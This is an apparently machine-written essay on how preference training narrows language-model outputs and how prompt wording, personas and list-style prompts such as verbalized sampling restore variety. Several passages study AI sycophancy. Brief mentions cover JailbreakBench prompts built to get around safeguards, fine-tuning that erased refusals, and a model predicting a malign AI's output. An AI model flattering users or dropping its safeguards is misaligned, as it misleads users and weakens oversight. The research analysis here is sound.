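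Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. They counted the approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. Training with GRPO reduced the average from 2.30 to 1.79 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 1.96 to 1.76 for one with 7 billion. The test included only problems with at least three known approaches that every version of the smaller model could solve repeatedly, so making fewer mistakes can't explain the drop. The base models already used only about two approaches per problem before GRPO.

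They also tested DIVER, a training method that rewards variety. The version that rewards differences in wording kept its wording-diversity score high, but the number of approaches fell to about 1.5 in both models. Over the last three-quarters of the smaller model's training, 81% of the improvement in that score came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. A claim that a training method preserves diversity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured diversity.

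After GRPO training, both models solved more OlympiadBench problems within 32 attempts, despite using fewer approaches. The smaller model solved 64.4%, up from 60.3%, and the larger one 71.7%, up from 66.5%. Lee and colleagues tested the value of variety more directly by comparing equally large sets of solutions that had the same expected accuracy per solution but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better. Using varied approaches therefore helps, but a large enough improvement in accuracy can outweigh the loss of variety.

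### When a narrow model is what the user wants

Some narrowing is deliberate. OpenAI meant text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from the many replies a person might write. If a model assigns 80% probability to a claim, a user who asks about it is better off hearing "Probably" every time than "Yes" in eight conversations out of ten and "No" in the other two. Sampling opinions at random also represents disagreement among people poorly, because each user sees only one opinion and can't tell how common it is. A developer who wants an assistant to reflect several views can train it to describe them all in one answer.

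This is a good defence for factual questions if the model can estimate its own uncertainty. If it can't, it may answer "Yes" every time, and asking again will no longer reveal the uncertainty. The defence is weaker for requests with no best answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally liked slogans higher, training can lead the language model to drop the other, though users gain nothing from the choice.

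Another defence is that much of the lost variety had little value. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among outputs that met a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models produced more of this variety than base or SFT models, though they often looked less varied when outputs below the threshold were also counted.

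Suppose a base model writes 100 stories, of which 20 are readable, each with a different plot, while a tuned model writes 95 readable stories with 30 plots between them. The tuned model produces more usable plots, but its readable stories are more alike. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that correct answers to school mathematics problems became more alike after training. In the mathematics results above, too, the more reliable model is ahead over a modest number of attempts, and the more varied one may catch up over a large number. For someone who reads five drafts, the tuned model may well be more varied in practice.

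Narrowing may also affect safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. A prompt sets the circumstances for the prediction, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty can do the same. One danger the paper describes is that the model may predict the output of a malign AI instead of a person. If this view of models is right, narrowing could help, because a model that always writes as the same trustworthy author is safer and easier to test than one that occasionally writes as a dangerous author. But if the remaining author is untrustworthy, every answer is affected.

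None of the studies in this section tested whether models that give more uniform answers to harmless questions also respond more predictably to dangerous requests. A model that always names oak may still respond unpredictably to a dangerous request, so its uniform answers are poor evidence of safety.

Narrowness is clearly a problem when a program can check hundreds of attempts, and in games where the opponent learns what to expect. The problem is easy to miss with slogans, names and plots, because each customer may be happy with a good motto until a competitor receives the same one. It is clearest in simulated surveys. A survey of a hundred people is meant to show how they differ, but a hundred samples from a narrow model may vary no more than one person's answers to the same question asked a hundred times.

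## How the wording of a prompt selects one mode over another

A model that answers "oak" almost every time somebody asks for a tree will name a pine or a spruce if the request is for a conifer. Rewording a request works well when it adds information about the answer the user wants, but merely demanding a better answer has been much less effective.

### One target for each prompt

The formula for the target distribution applies to one prompt at a time, so rewording a request can change both the probability that the reference model gives an answer and the score that the answer earns. Suppose a rhymed and an unrhymed poem about autumn are equally probable under the reference model, but the unrhymed one scores 0.3 lower because raters like rhyme. At β = 0.1, the target gives the unrhymed poem about 5% of their combined probability. If a request for free verse reverses the gap in score but leaves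 the reference probabilities equal, the unrhymed poem gets about 95%.

Wording can matter just as much when both poems earn the same reward, because raters' typicality bias raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities, using γ = 3 and treating each poem as a single fixed text.

| Request | Unrhymed poem under the reference model | Unrhymed poem after sharpening |
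|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about autumn" | 0.02 | about 1 in 118,000 |
| "Write a poem about autumn for a modern poetry magazine" | 0.30 | 7% |
| "Write a free-verse poem about autumn" | 0.60 | 77% |

The middle figure is 0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³), or about 0.07. Sharpening with γ = 3 cubes the odds, so odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 117,649. Wording therefore acts like a switch. A hint that doubled the reference probability from 0.02 to 0.04 would leave the unrhymed poem at about 1 in 14,000, and the user would conclude that the hint did nothing. Near even odds, each percentage point added under the reference model adds about three after sharpening.

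Wording that switches the model from one mode to another redirects its answers but doesn't necessarily widen them. For the rhymed and unrhymed poems each to appear at least a tenth of the time after sharpening, the reference model has to produce the unrhymed one between about 32% and 68% of the time. Without sharpening, anything from 10% to 90% would be enough. If the wording makes the reference model produce the unrhymed poem 90% of the time, the rhymed one appears only about once in 730 attempts after sharpening.

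The formula is only a guide to how a real model responds to a new prompt. Training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, and a user's exact wording may never have appeared in training. The model then relies on what it learned from other prompts, and its behavior may be far from the formula's target for that wording.

### What counts as reliable elicitation

A prompt reliably elicits a behaviour if the behaviour is probable enough to appear within the number of samples the user can afford, and if the user can recognise it when it does. Let p be its probability under the prompt. The number of independent samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

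n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

This comes to 2,995 samples at p = 0.001 and 59 at p = 0.05. For the unrhymed poem in the table, it comes to about 352,000 samples with the first request, 40 with the second and 3 with the third.

By the same arithmetic, 100 samples without a success rule out only values of p above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The model may still be able to produce the answer with a lower probability.

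Recognising a success also gets harder as p falls. Suppose a checker accepts every real success but also 1% of the failures. At p = 0.05, about 84% of the answers it accepts are real successes, while at p = 0.001 only about 9% are. A rewording that raises p therefore reduces the number of samples needed and makes an accepted answer more likely to be a real success.

How often a model must answer correctly to count as reliable depends on the use. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School Generative AI Labs, 2025) tested GPT-4o 100 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model was right in most attempts on about 47% of the questions, but right in every attempt on only about 30%. If one correct answer in 100 attempts were enough, random guessing among the four options would pass almost every question.

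### Why a quality label can work in a base model

People often add words such as "expert" or "award-winning" to a prompt in the hope of a better answer, and for a base model there is a sound reason to expect this to help. Its training text mixes many sources, and it has to infer from the prompt which kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit:

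P(next token | context) = sum over sources of P(next token | context, source) × P(source | context)

Whoever writes the context decides which source the model imitates. For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the second factor for Reddit, and the model continues in what the paper calls a "Reddit mode".

A quality label can shift that factor too. Suppose that a fifth of the jokes in the training text are good, and that the words "award-winning" come before 10% of the good ones and 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a joke introduced this way is good is 0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 56%. But if websites attach the phrase to good and bad jokes at the same rate, the label leaves the chance at 20%.

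Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. Its user can condition on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, a heading that promises a brilliant proof conditions the model on someone having written that heading, and people who write bad proofs use such headings too.

Developers can make a label more trustworthy by attaching it themselves before training. In an early demonstration, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a toxicity classifier over each sentence of the training text and put a marker for good or bad in front of it. They then trained a small model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the marked text. When they prompted it with the good marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141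 for a model trained in the ordinary way.

The good marker worked because it matched the classifier's scores, which gave the model a consistent pattern to learn. Its meaning was also narrow. In separate experiments, Korbak and colleagues used markers for text free of personal information and for code that followed a style guide, but none of these markers stood for excellent writing or reasoning. The markers reduced variety somewhat but did not collapse it. They also did not give full control, since an automated search for hostile prompts kept making the replies more toxic over ten rounds.

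Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested an existing label, each page's web address. They put the address before the text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without one. They invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, such as one for a quiz site, and added it to the prompts. This raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2. A standard model, trained without addresses, gained 0.1 points from the same change.

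With 1,000 questions per test and one training run per model, a difference of half a point is weak evidence. The result is clearer on one test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. Including the address of a real trivia site raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while including the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The prompts differed only in the source that the address suggested.

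### Why the label may add little after preference training

Preference training has already selected for answers that people rate highly, so asking a chat model for a good answer largely repeats that selection. In the joke example, the label multiplies the odds of a good joke by five, which raises a base model's chance of producing one from 20% to 56%. If preference training has already raised that chance to 99%, the same label raises it to 99.8%.

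Preference training selects for highly rated answers, which may not be what the user has in mind. Someone who is tired of the police report joke and asks for "a truly brilliant joke about coffee" hasn't said what was wrong with it. If the reward model scored that joke highest for the plain request, adding "truly brilliant" is unlikely to make another joke score higher. The reference model's probabilities may not change much either, so the same joke can come back.

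If this argument is right, demanding excellence should have a small effect, though not necessarily none. Raters may have rewarded longer or more formal answers when a prompt demanded excellence, in which case the demand would produce such answers. A model may also fall well short of its best on hard problems. But an instruction to check each step of a calculation differs from a demand for brilliance because it specifies a method.

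### Politeness, praise and threats

One test of tone gives little evidence that demanding effort from a model improves its answers. Meincke and colleagues opened science questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's scores didn't differ significantly between the two under any of their standards for a correct answer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored about 7 points higher with "please" when the standard was answering a question correctly more than half the time, but showed no clear difference under the stricter standards.

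Individual questions moved much more. GPT-4o's success rate differed between the two wordings by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are extreme cases picked from 198 questions, but with 100 attempts per wording, chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps that large. The temperature of 0 may be part of the explanation, because at that setting a tiny shift in probability can change which token the model picks. The wording did switch the model between answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so neither phrase would help someone who didn't already know which questions it suited.

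*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for praise and threats. GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each of several tones. Its average accuracy was 88.63% with a sycophantic tone, 88.47% with a very polite one and 88.72% with a threatening one. The largest gap, 0.25 percentage points, amounts to fewer than two questions out of 570. Accuracy varied more across the ten runs with the very polite tone, from 87.72% to 89.82%.

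Both experiments tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on questions with a single right answer. Neither supports the idea that GPT-4o gives its better answers only when a prompt is polite or threatening. They don't show whether tone affects stories or advice, where an answer can change in style without becoming right or wrong.

### Expert personas

Telling a model that it is an expert is more complicated, because the role suggests a vocabulary and an audience as well as a standard. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, both with no role and with a general instruction such as "You are an expert economist". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced each answer.

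| | No role | General expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 |

The general role made the answers deeper and less clear by nearly the same amount, and did not change their accuracy. More detailed roles, matched to each question, made the answers deeper and less clear still, and also longer. The preferable style depended on the question. The general role scored 0.01 higher than no role on requests for advice and 0.1 lower on requests for an explanation. A language model judged all the answers and may have scored length and technical terms as depth, so the gain in depth is less certain than the loss of clarity. On this evidence, the role selected a specialist's way of writing, which some users want, but did not improve the answers overall.

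Results conflict on questions with a known answer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B correctly put the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice at 35/36, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician.

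In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and got a more favourable result. Depending on the model and the type of persona, an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. But people use expert roles to get better answers, and even in one of the best cases, Llama 3.1 70B with a persona matched to each question's field, the role significantly improved results on only 37% of the tasks. The two teams used different models, personas and tests, any of which could explain why one found harm where the other mostly didn't.

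The same experiment included 18 personas that shouldn't matter, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst of these for each task and found drops in accuracy of almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of 18 would show a small drop by chance, but not one that large. So a persona can change a model's accuracy a lot without telling it anything about the task, and a user who adds one can't assume that the expertise it mentions caused the change.

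Personas worked better when they described behaviour that models had already learned in training. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor, their refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9% on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For two models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, the rate stayed at 0% with every persona. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which contained no safety examples and appears to have erased the earlier safety training. They conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that a model still has after training.

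That conclusion fits the arithmetic of the switch. A persona can make a behaviour common if its reference probability is 30%, but if fine-tuning has pushed that probability down to one in a million, even a thousandfold increase leaves the behaviour rare. Two models are too few to establish the rule in general, though, and a few hundred samples without a refusal don't show whether refusals have disappeared or are just very unlikely.

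### Asking a question instead of stating a belief

Some of the best evidence that wording selects a mode comes from sycophancy, here in the broader sense of telling users what they want to hear. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, held the topic constant and varied only how the user phrased it. The researchers began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten assertions, which were plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") or convictions ("I am convinced that…") on either side of the issue. The beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user".

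GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults, with a maximum total score of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, sycophancy increased with the user's certainty and was higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

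The reward can explain this result. Sycophancy grows in training when answers that agree with the user get a higher reward than answers that don't. A user who only asks a question states no belief, so an answer can't get extra reward for agreeing. Training then rewards answers on the same topic differently and moves the model toward a different target. However, the experiment tested finished commercial models, so it can't show whether preference training or some other stage produced the difference.

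Dubois and colleagues then tested whether a rewrite could reduce sycophancy when the user had made a statement. In the control condition, the model repeated the statement and responded to it. Converted into odds, their estimates give these reductions compared with the control:

| What happened to the statement | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| A separate model turned it into a question, and the responding model saw only the question | 5.4-fold |
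| The responding model turned it into a question, then answered | 2.6-fold |
| The responding model had an instruction to respond without being sycophantic | 1.9-fold |

Removing the belief from the prompt worked better than telling the model to ignore it. The order of the first two rows is consistent with this, since a model that does its own rewriting still has the original statement in its context. Changing "I" to "the user" in the statement gave only about a 1.3-fold reduction, less than the direct instruction.

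The scoring method probably exaggerates the gap between questions and statements. Two of the five faults are excessive agreement and failure to disagree, and there is less room for either when the user hasn't taken a position. In the rewriting test, the responding model also began its reply by repeating the question instead of the statement, which may have made the rest of the reply look less like agreement to a grader. Sycophancy was low overall, with a median score of 1 out of 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher scores than GPT-5, but both scored questions lower than statements.

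Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment couldn't measure whether the less sycophantic replies were also more accurate. Every test was a single exchange written by a model. The rewriting also wasn't always neutral. One negative statement about hospital stays became an open question, but a claim that depression isn't primarily caused by a chemical imbalance became "Is depression not primarily caused by a chemical imbalance in the brain?", which still favors one answer.

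Within these limits, the finding is useful because it is easy to apply. A plain-language summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it, and suggests that developers put the rewriting instruction in the system prompt. It also notes that some validation may be appropriate in real conversations. A grieving user, for instance, may not want an assistant that debates every statement.

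### Adding information or demanding excellence

These results make more sense if we ask whether a phrase changes what counts as a good answer. "Write this for ten-year-olds" changes it, because an explanation that suited a specialist would now be a poor one. "Write an outstanding explanation" leaves it unchanged, since the phrase applies equally to any explanation. One test is to imagine giving the request to a competent stranger. The added words contain information about the task if they would lead the stranger to write something different, and not just to try harder.

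Worked examples contain a lot of information about which answer is wanted. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared ways of prompting eight models to judge the politeness and offensiveness of texts. Prompts with worked examples did best or tied for best with seven of the eight models on each task. For Claude Haiku 4.5, examples reduced the error on offensiveness from 28.9% to 5.3%, while a persona raised it to 48.4%. An example shows the model where the people who set the task draw the line between offensive and inoffensive, which a persona leaves unspecified. With a persona, several models' judgments went consistently in the wrong direction.

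Even a routine instruction about format can help. When Meincke and colleagues removed the line that told GPT-4o how to format its answer, the share of questions it got right in all 100 attempts fell by about 9 percentage points. The share it got right more than half the time didn't change significantly. The format instruction made the model more consistent on questions it could already usually answer, but didn't noticeably increase the number of those questions. They acknowledge that a format instruction might hurt in other cases.

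Most real prompts mix the two kinds of wording. "You are an experienced cardiologist" adds almost nothing to a question that is plainly about the heart, but it suggests that the reader wants clinical detail. That would explain why personas changed depth and clarity more than accuracy. Users can ask directly for clinical detail or plain language, without relying on what the model associates with a profession.

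To write an informative prompt, the user must also already have the information. It's easy to ask for free verse or a coffee joke without police. But a mathematician who needs an unusual proof often can't describe it without having already found it, and someone who asks for a joke in which cold brew takes a gap year has written most of the joke. An informative prompt may also produce the same answer repeatedly, because ruling out the old mode doesn't stop the model from concentrating on a new one. Users who can't describe the missing answer need another approach, such as asking for several answers at once or searching automatically for a better system prompt.

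## Prompts that ask for many answers

Asking for five coffee jokes instead of one is often enough to get something other than the police report joke, without having to describe the joke you want. This works because people who write lists of jokes rarely include the same joke twice. Several prompting methods use this idea or others to make a set of answers more varied, but the average answer is often somewhat worse.

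### The methods as procedures

The table starts with the direct prompt for comparison. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request.

| Method | Example prompt | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | "Tell me a joke about coffee." | Send the request afresh for each answer |
| Plain list | "Tell me five jokes about coffee." | Get all five in one reply |
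| Several turns | "Tell me another one." | Stay in one conversation and ask again after each joke |
| Verbalized sampling | "Tell me five jokes about coffee and give the probability of each." | Get five in one reply, then use them all or pick one |
| String Seed of Thought | "Write a long random string, then use it to choose which coffee joke to tell." | Have the model write a new string for each answer |
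| Set of system prompts | "Write every joke as a mock news report." | Write several such instructions and pick one at random for each answer |

When a model is asked for a joke in several separate conversations, each answer is sampled independently. In a list or a continuing conversation, the earlier jokes are part of the context, and the model is less likely to repeat one because that would be an odd way to continue.

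String Seed of Thought keeps the answers separate and has the model produce its own randomness by writing a string of characters. A model may strongly favour one joke, or one "random" number, and still vary the characters in a long string. Simple arithmetic can combine those small variations into a nearly fair choice. To choose between two jokes, for example, the model adds up the character codes in its string and tells one joke if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. If each character independently has a 70% chance of an even code, the sum of ten codes is even with probability (1 + 0.4^10) / 2, or about 50.005%.

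This fails if the model writes nearly the same string every time, because the characters then don't vary independently. The model also has to do the sum correctly. For an open-ended request, it must think of the options too. The string can therefore spread its answers more evenly over ideas it already has, but can't supply new ones.

### Why a list can escape the mode

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, argue that different prompts collapse to different modes. They start from a model that typicality bias has sharpened until it gives only the base model's most probable reply to any prompt. Asked for one joke, this model gives the most probable joke. Asked for five, it gives the most probable list, in which several jokes have equal weight. Asked for jokes with probabilities, it describes a distribution, which they say can approximate the distribution over jokes that the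 base model learned in pretraining.

The argument for a single joke also holds for a list, because the target distribution applies to the whole reply. But a completely collapsed model would give the same list every time, so six requests for five jokes would produce 30 jokes, only five of them distinct. A diversity measure that averages over pairs of answers would barely reflect this repetition, because only 75 of the 435 pairs would be the same joke twice and the other 83% would differ.

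When current models are asked for a list several times, they repeat some answers and add some new ones. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every answer they could think of, and repeated each request until they had 50 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about seven answers per reply, so identical lists would have contained only about seven distinct answers in total. On average, 24 of its 50 answers were distinct. GPT-5.4 had 27 distinct answers out of 50.

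The most probable list may not represent the base model's whole range. Suppose a base model tells four jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If lists avoid repetition but otherwise favour common jokes, the most probable list of two always contains the 40% and 30% jokes. The other two never appear, although they make up 30% of the jokes the base model tells. A model that collapses onto the most probable list therefore recovers the few most common answers but can still lose the rare ones.

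The claim about probabilities requires even more of the model. The web has plenty of joke lists, but hardly any give each joke's frequency, so nothing guarantees that the most probable reply contains accurate figures. Verbalized sampling might also work because the request is unusual. Raters mostly compare answers to ordinary requests, so training may have narrowed the replies to unusual ones much less. Higher diversity scores are consistent with either explanation.

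### Results for poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1. They asked the models to continue 100 poems and 100 stories and to write jokes on 100 topics, and collected 30 answers to each request. With list prompts and verbalized sampling, each reply contained five answers, because quality fell when the model had to write too many at once. The scores below are 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers to the same request, so a higher score means more varied answers.

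| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Several turns | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Standard verbalized sampling scored 1.6 times as high as the direct prompt on stories, 1.9 times on poems and 2.1 times on jokes. Most of that gain doesn't depend on asking for probabilities, since the plain list produced 59% of it on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes.

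For example, one prompt asked for a story that began with the words "Without a goodbye". Three replies to the direct prompt were all about a woman called Elara who vanished from a shared home, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend who emailed to announce a move to Patagonia, another was about the last star in the universe going out, and a third was about a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song.

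Human raters also found the outputs more varied with verbalized sampling. For each task, 30 people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average for poems rose from 1.90 with the direct prompt to 2.39 with verbalized sampling. This increase in variety, not quality, appears to be the source of the 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores" that the team reports. By the same calculation, the ratings rose by 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

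The ratings also support asking for probabilities more strongly than the automatic scores do. For jokes, the plain list scored 2.93, close to verbalized sampling's 3.01. For stories, it scored 2.76, barely above the direct prompt's 2.74, while verbalized sampling scored 3.06. This evidence is only suggestive because each task had just ten topics.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers for quality. Compared with the direct prompt, standard verbalized sampling lowered the grade by 4.3 points for two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 2.7 points for their larger versions. Average grades for poems were in the 60s. Having the model reason first removed almost all of the loss, and spreading the request over several turns raised the larger models' grade by 5.0 points. The larger models also gained more variety than the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable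 models benefit more from the method, though four models from two companies are weak evidence of a general trend.

Verbalized sampling is useful even when users can adjust the temperature, and they can combine the two. In tests of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, it kept a better balance of quality and variety than the direct prompt or the plain list.

### Recovering the base model's variety

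Zhang and colleagues measured Tülu 3 70B's diversity on the poem task at different stages of training to see how far prompting could restore the base model's variety. The base model scored 45.4. With direct prompts, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout. After DPO, the score was 66.8% of the base model's with verbalized sampling and 23.8% with direct prompts.

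Verbalized sampling restored about 19.5 of the 34.6 points of variety lost under the direct prompt, or 56%. The 66.8% is higher because it is a share of the base model's total variety, including the part the direct prompt kept. The result covers one model family and one task. Since some of a base model's variety is incoherent text, matching it fully wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

Still, this is good evidence that post-training left the model able to give many different answers. Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, so the trained model already had the ability to produce the extra variety.

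Asking for less typical answers could also produce more false or harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced neither safety nor factual accuracy. They checked accuracy with commonsense questions. Neither check covers the quality of open-ended writing, which their own grades showed was lower with the standard version.

### Asking for unlikely answers

Verbalized sampling also lets users roughly control how varied the answers are. A prompt can ask for five answers that each have a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.001. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems, stories and jokes, lower thresholds produced more varied answers.

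Taken literally, many of these thresholds exclude nothing, because any particular story of a few hundred words has a probability far below 0.001, including the one in which Elara vanishes. The number makes sense only if it applies to kinds of story, which the prompt doesn't define. In practice, a low threshold seems to work as an instruction to avoid the obvious answer. Unlike a demand for brilliance, it indicates which answers the user wants.

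Rare answers aren't necessarily good ones. A coffee joke, for example, may be rare because nobody found it funny enough to repeat. The experiment shows that a user can push the model further from its typical answers, but how far is worth going depends on the task.

### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

A stated probability does not show how often the model would give that answer to a direct prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, 95% of the replies were California and nearly all the rest were Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated were far more even.

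The stated probabilities might instead reflect how common each answer is in text, and the evidence for this is better. Zhang and colleagues averaged the stated probabilities for states over ten trials and compared them with how often each name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was only 0.12. But a model could produce sensible figures for states just by knowing which ones are large and famous, without any access to what it learned about word frequencies, and it has no such facts to use for jokes and stories.

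Single replies look much less reliable than the average. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues show a reply that gives Alaska a probability of 0.17 and Vermont 0.12, both far too high for any ordinary collection of English text. In their coffee example, the probabilities of the five jokes add up to 0.47, and the usual police report joke isn't among them.

Other results suggest that the exact number doesn't matter much. Prompts that asked for a "percentage" or a "confidence" also increased variety, and "confidence" worked best over several turns, even though confidence in a joke isn't a frequency. When the team simulated conversations, they had to pick one candidate reply at each turn. Weighting the choice by the stated probabilities worked well in one design, while picking at random regardless of them worked well in another.

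The figures can still be useful when a task has a known set of options. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions that it couldn't sample from, so it makes sense to have the model write out the distribution and an ordinary program sample from it. The samples will follow the stated probabilities, but the user has to check those probabilities against real data.

### When a plain list does as well

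Liu and colleagues compared prompts with and without probabilities. The prompts asked for all possible answers instead of five. They used 23 simple questions with a known set of answers, such as the days of the week, and 92 open-ended ones. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest possible sum.

The table gives coverage in percent after 50 answers. The highest possible total for the open-ended questions is based on 200 excellent answers, so 50 answers could reach at most 25%.

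| | GPT-4o, simple | GPT-4o, open-ended | Llama 3.1 8B, simple | Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List request in the user's message | 89.8 | 11.0 | 88.6 | 10.0 |
| The same, with probabilities | 84.3 | 8.7 | 89.8 | 9.2 |
| List request in the system prompt | 68.1 | 7.3 | 72.0 | 8.9 |
| The same, with probabilities | 68.6 | 7.3 | 79.2 | 9.1 |

When the instruction was in the user's message, asking for probabilities made GPT-4o clearly worse on both sets of questions. With the instruction in the system prompt, as in the original version of verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities made almost no difference to GPT-4o and helped Llama on the simple questions. For GPT-4o, the position of the instruction mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. A plain request in the user's message was the best option or close to it in every column.

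This doesn't overturn the results on poems and stories. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time and measured the average distance between them, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and counted distinct answers by quality. The open-ended questions also include requests for short items such as titles. The two teams largely agree on short answers, because adding probabilities gained little over a plain list for jokes as well. For longer writing, the story ratings remain the best reason to ask for probabilities.

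Asking for longer lists increases variety but lowers quality. Across 18 open models, asking for one answer at a time produced an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, asking for two at a time produced 18.3, and asking for all 50 at once produced 27.8. Average quality on a scale of 1 to 10 fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7. Within a list, later answers were worse and more uneven than earlier ones. On the open-ended set, answers from the full list were about a third as long as those from single requests.

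The reward model that produced these quality scores may score typical text higher, just as raters prefer it, so some of the decline may come from answers being unfamiliar rather than worse. This explanation fits the shorter answers less well, because a story written as one item in a list has less room to develop and may be worse for that reason.

### Searching for system prompts that behave differently

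Giving each answer a different system prompt avoids squeezing several into one reply. The difficulty is that ten instructions can look different and still lead to the same joke. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, automated the search for instructions that change what the model does. Their method, SEPO (system prompt ensemble optimization), works as follows:

1. Choose five example requests from the task and a default system prompt for comparison.
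2. Have another language model, gpt-oss-20b, write new system prompts by revising earlier ones in light of the answers they produced. To keep the search broad, group similar prompts and revise the most promising one from each group.
3. Answer each example request twice under every new prompt, have gpt-oss-20b grade the answers, and discard any prompt whose average grade falls below a threshold.
4. Measure how far the model's behaviour under each remaining prompt differs from its behaviour under the default and under every prompt already chosen. The smallest of these differences is the prompt's score.
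5. After four steps of revision, add the prompt with the highest score to the set. Repeat until the set has ten.

Scoring each candidate by its smallest difference from the default and the prompts already chosen stops the search from adding near-duplicates. Suppose candidate A differs from the default by 0.30 but from a chosen prompt by only 0.05, while candidate B differs from them by 0.15 and 0.12. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.12, so SEPO adds B, even though A is further from the default.

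To measure behaviour, SEPO takes an answer written under one prompt and computes how probable each token would have been under the other. If the two probabilities for a token are p and q, and m is their average, an answer written under the prompt that gave p contributes

½ × (ln p − ln m)²

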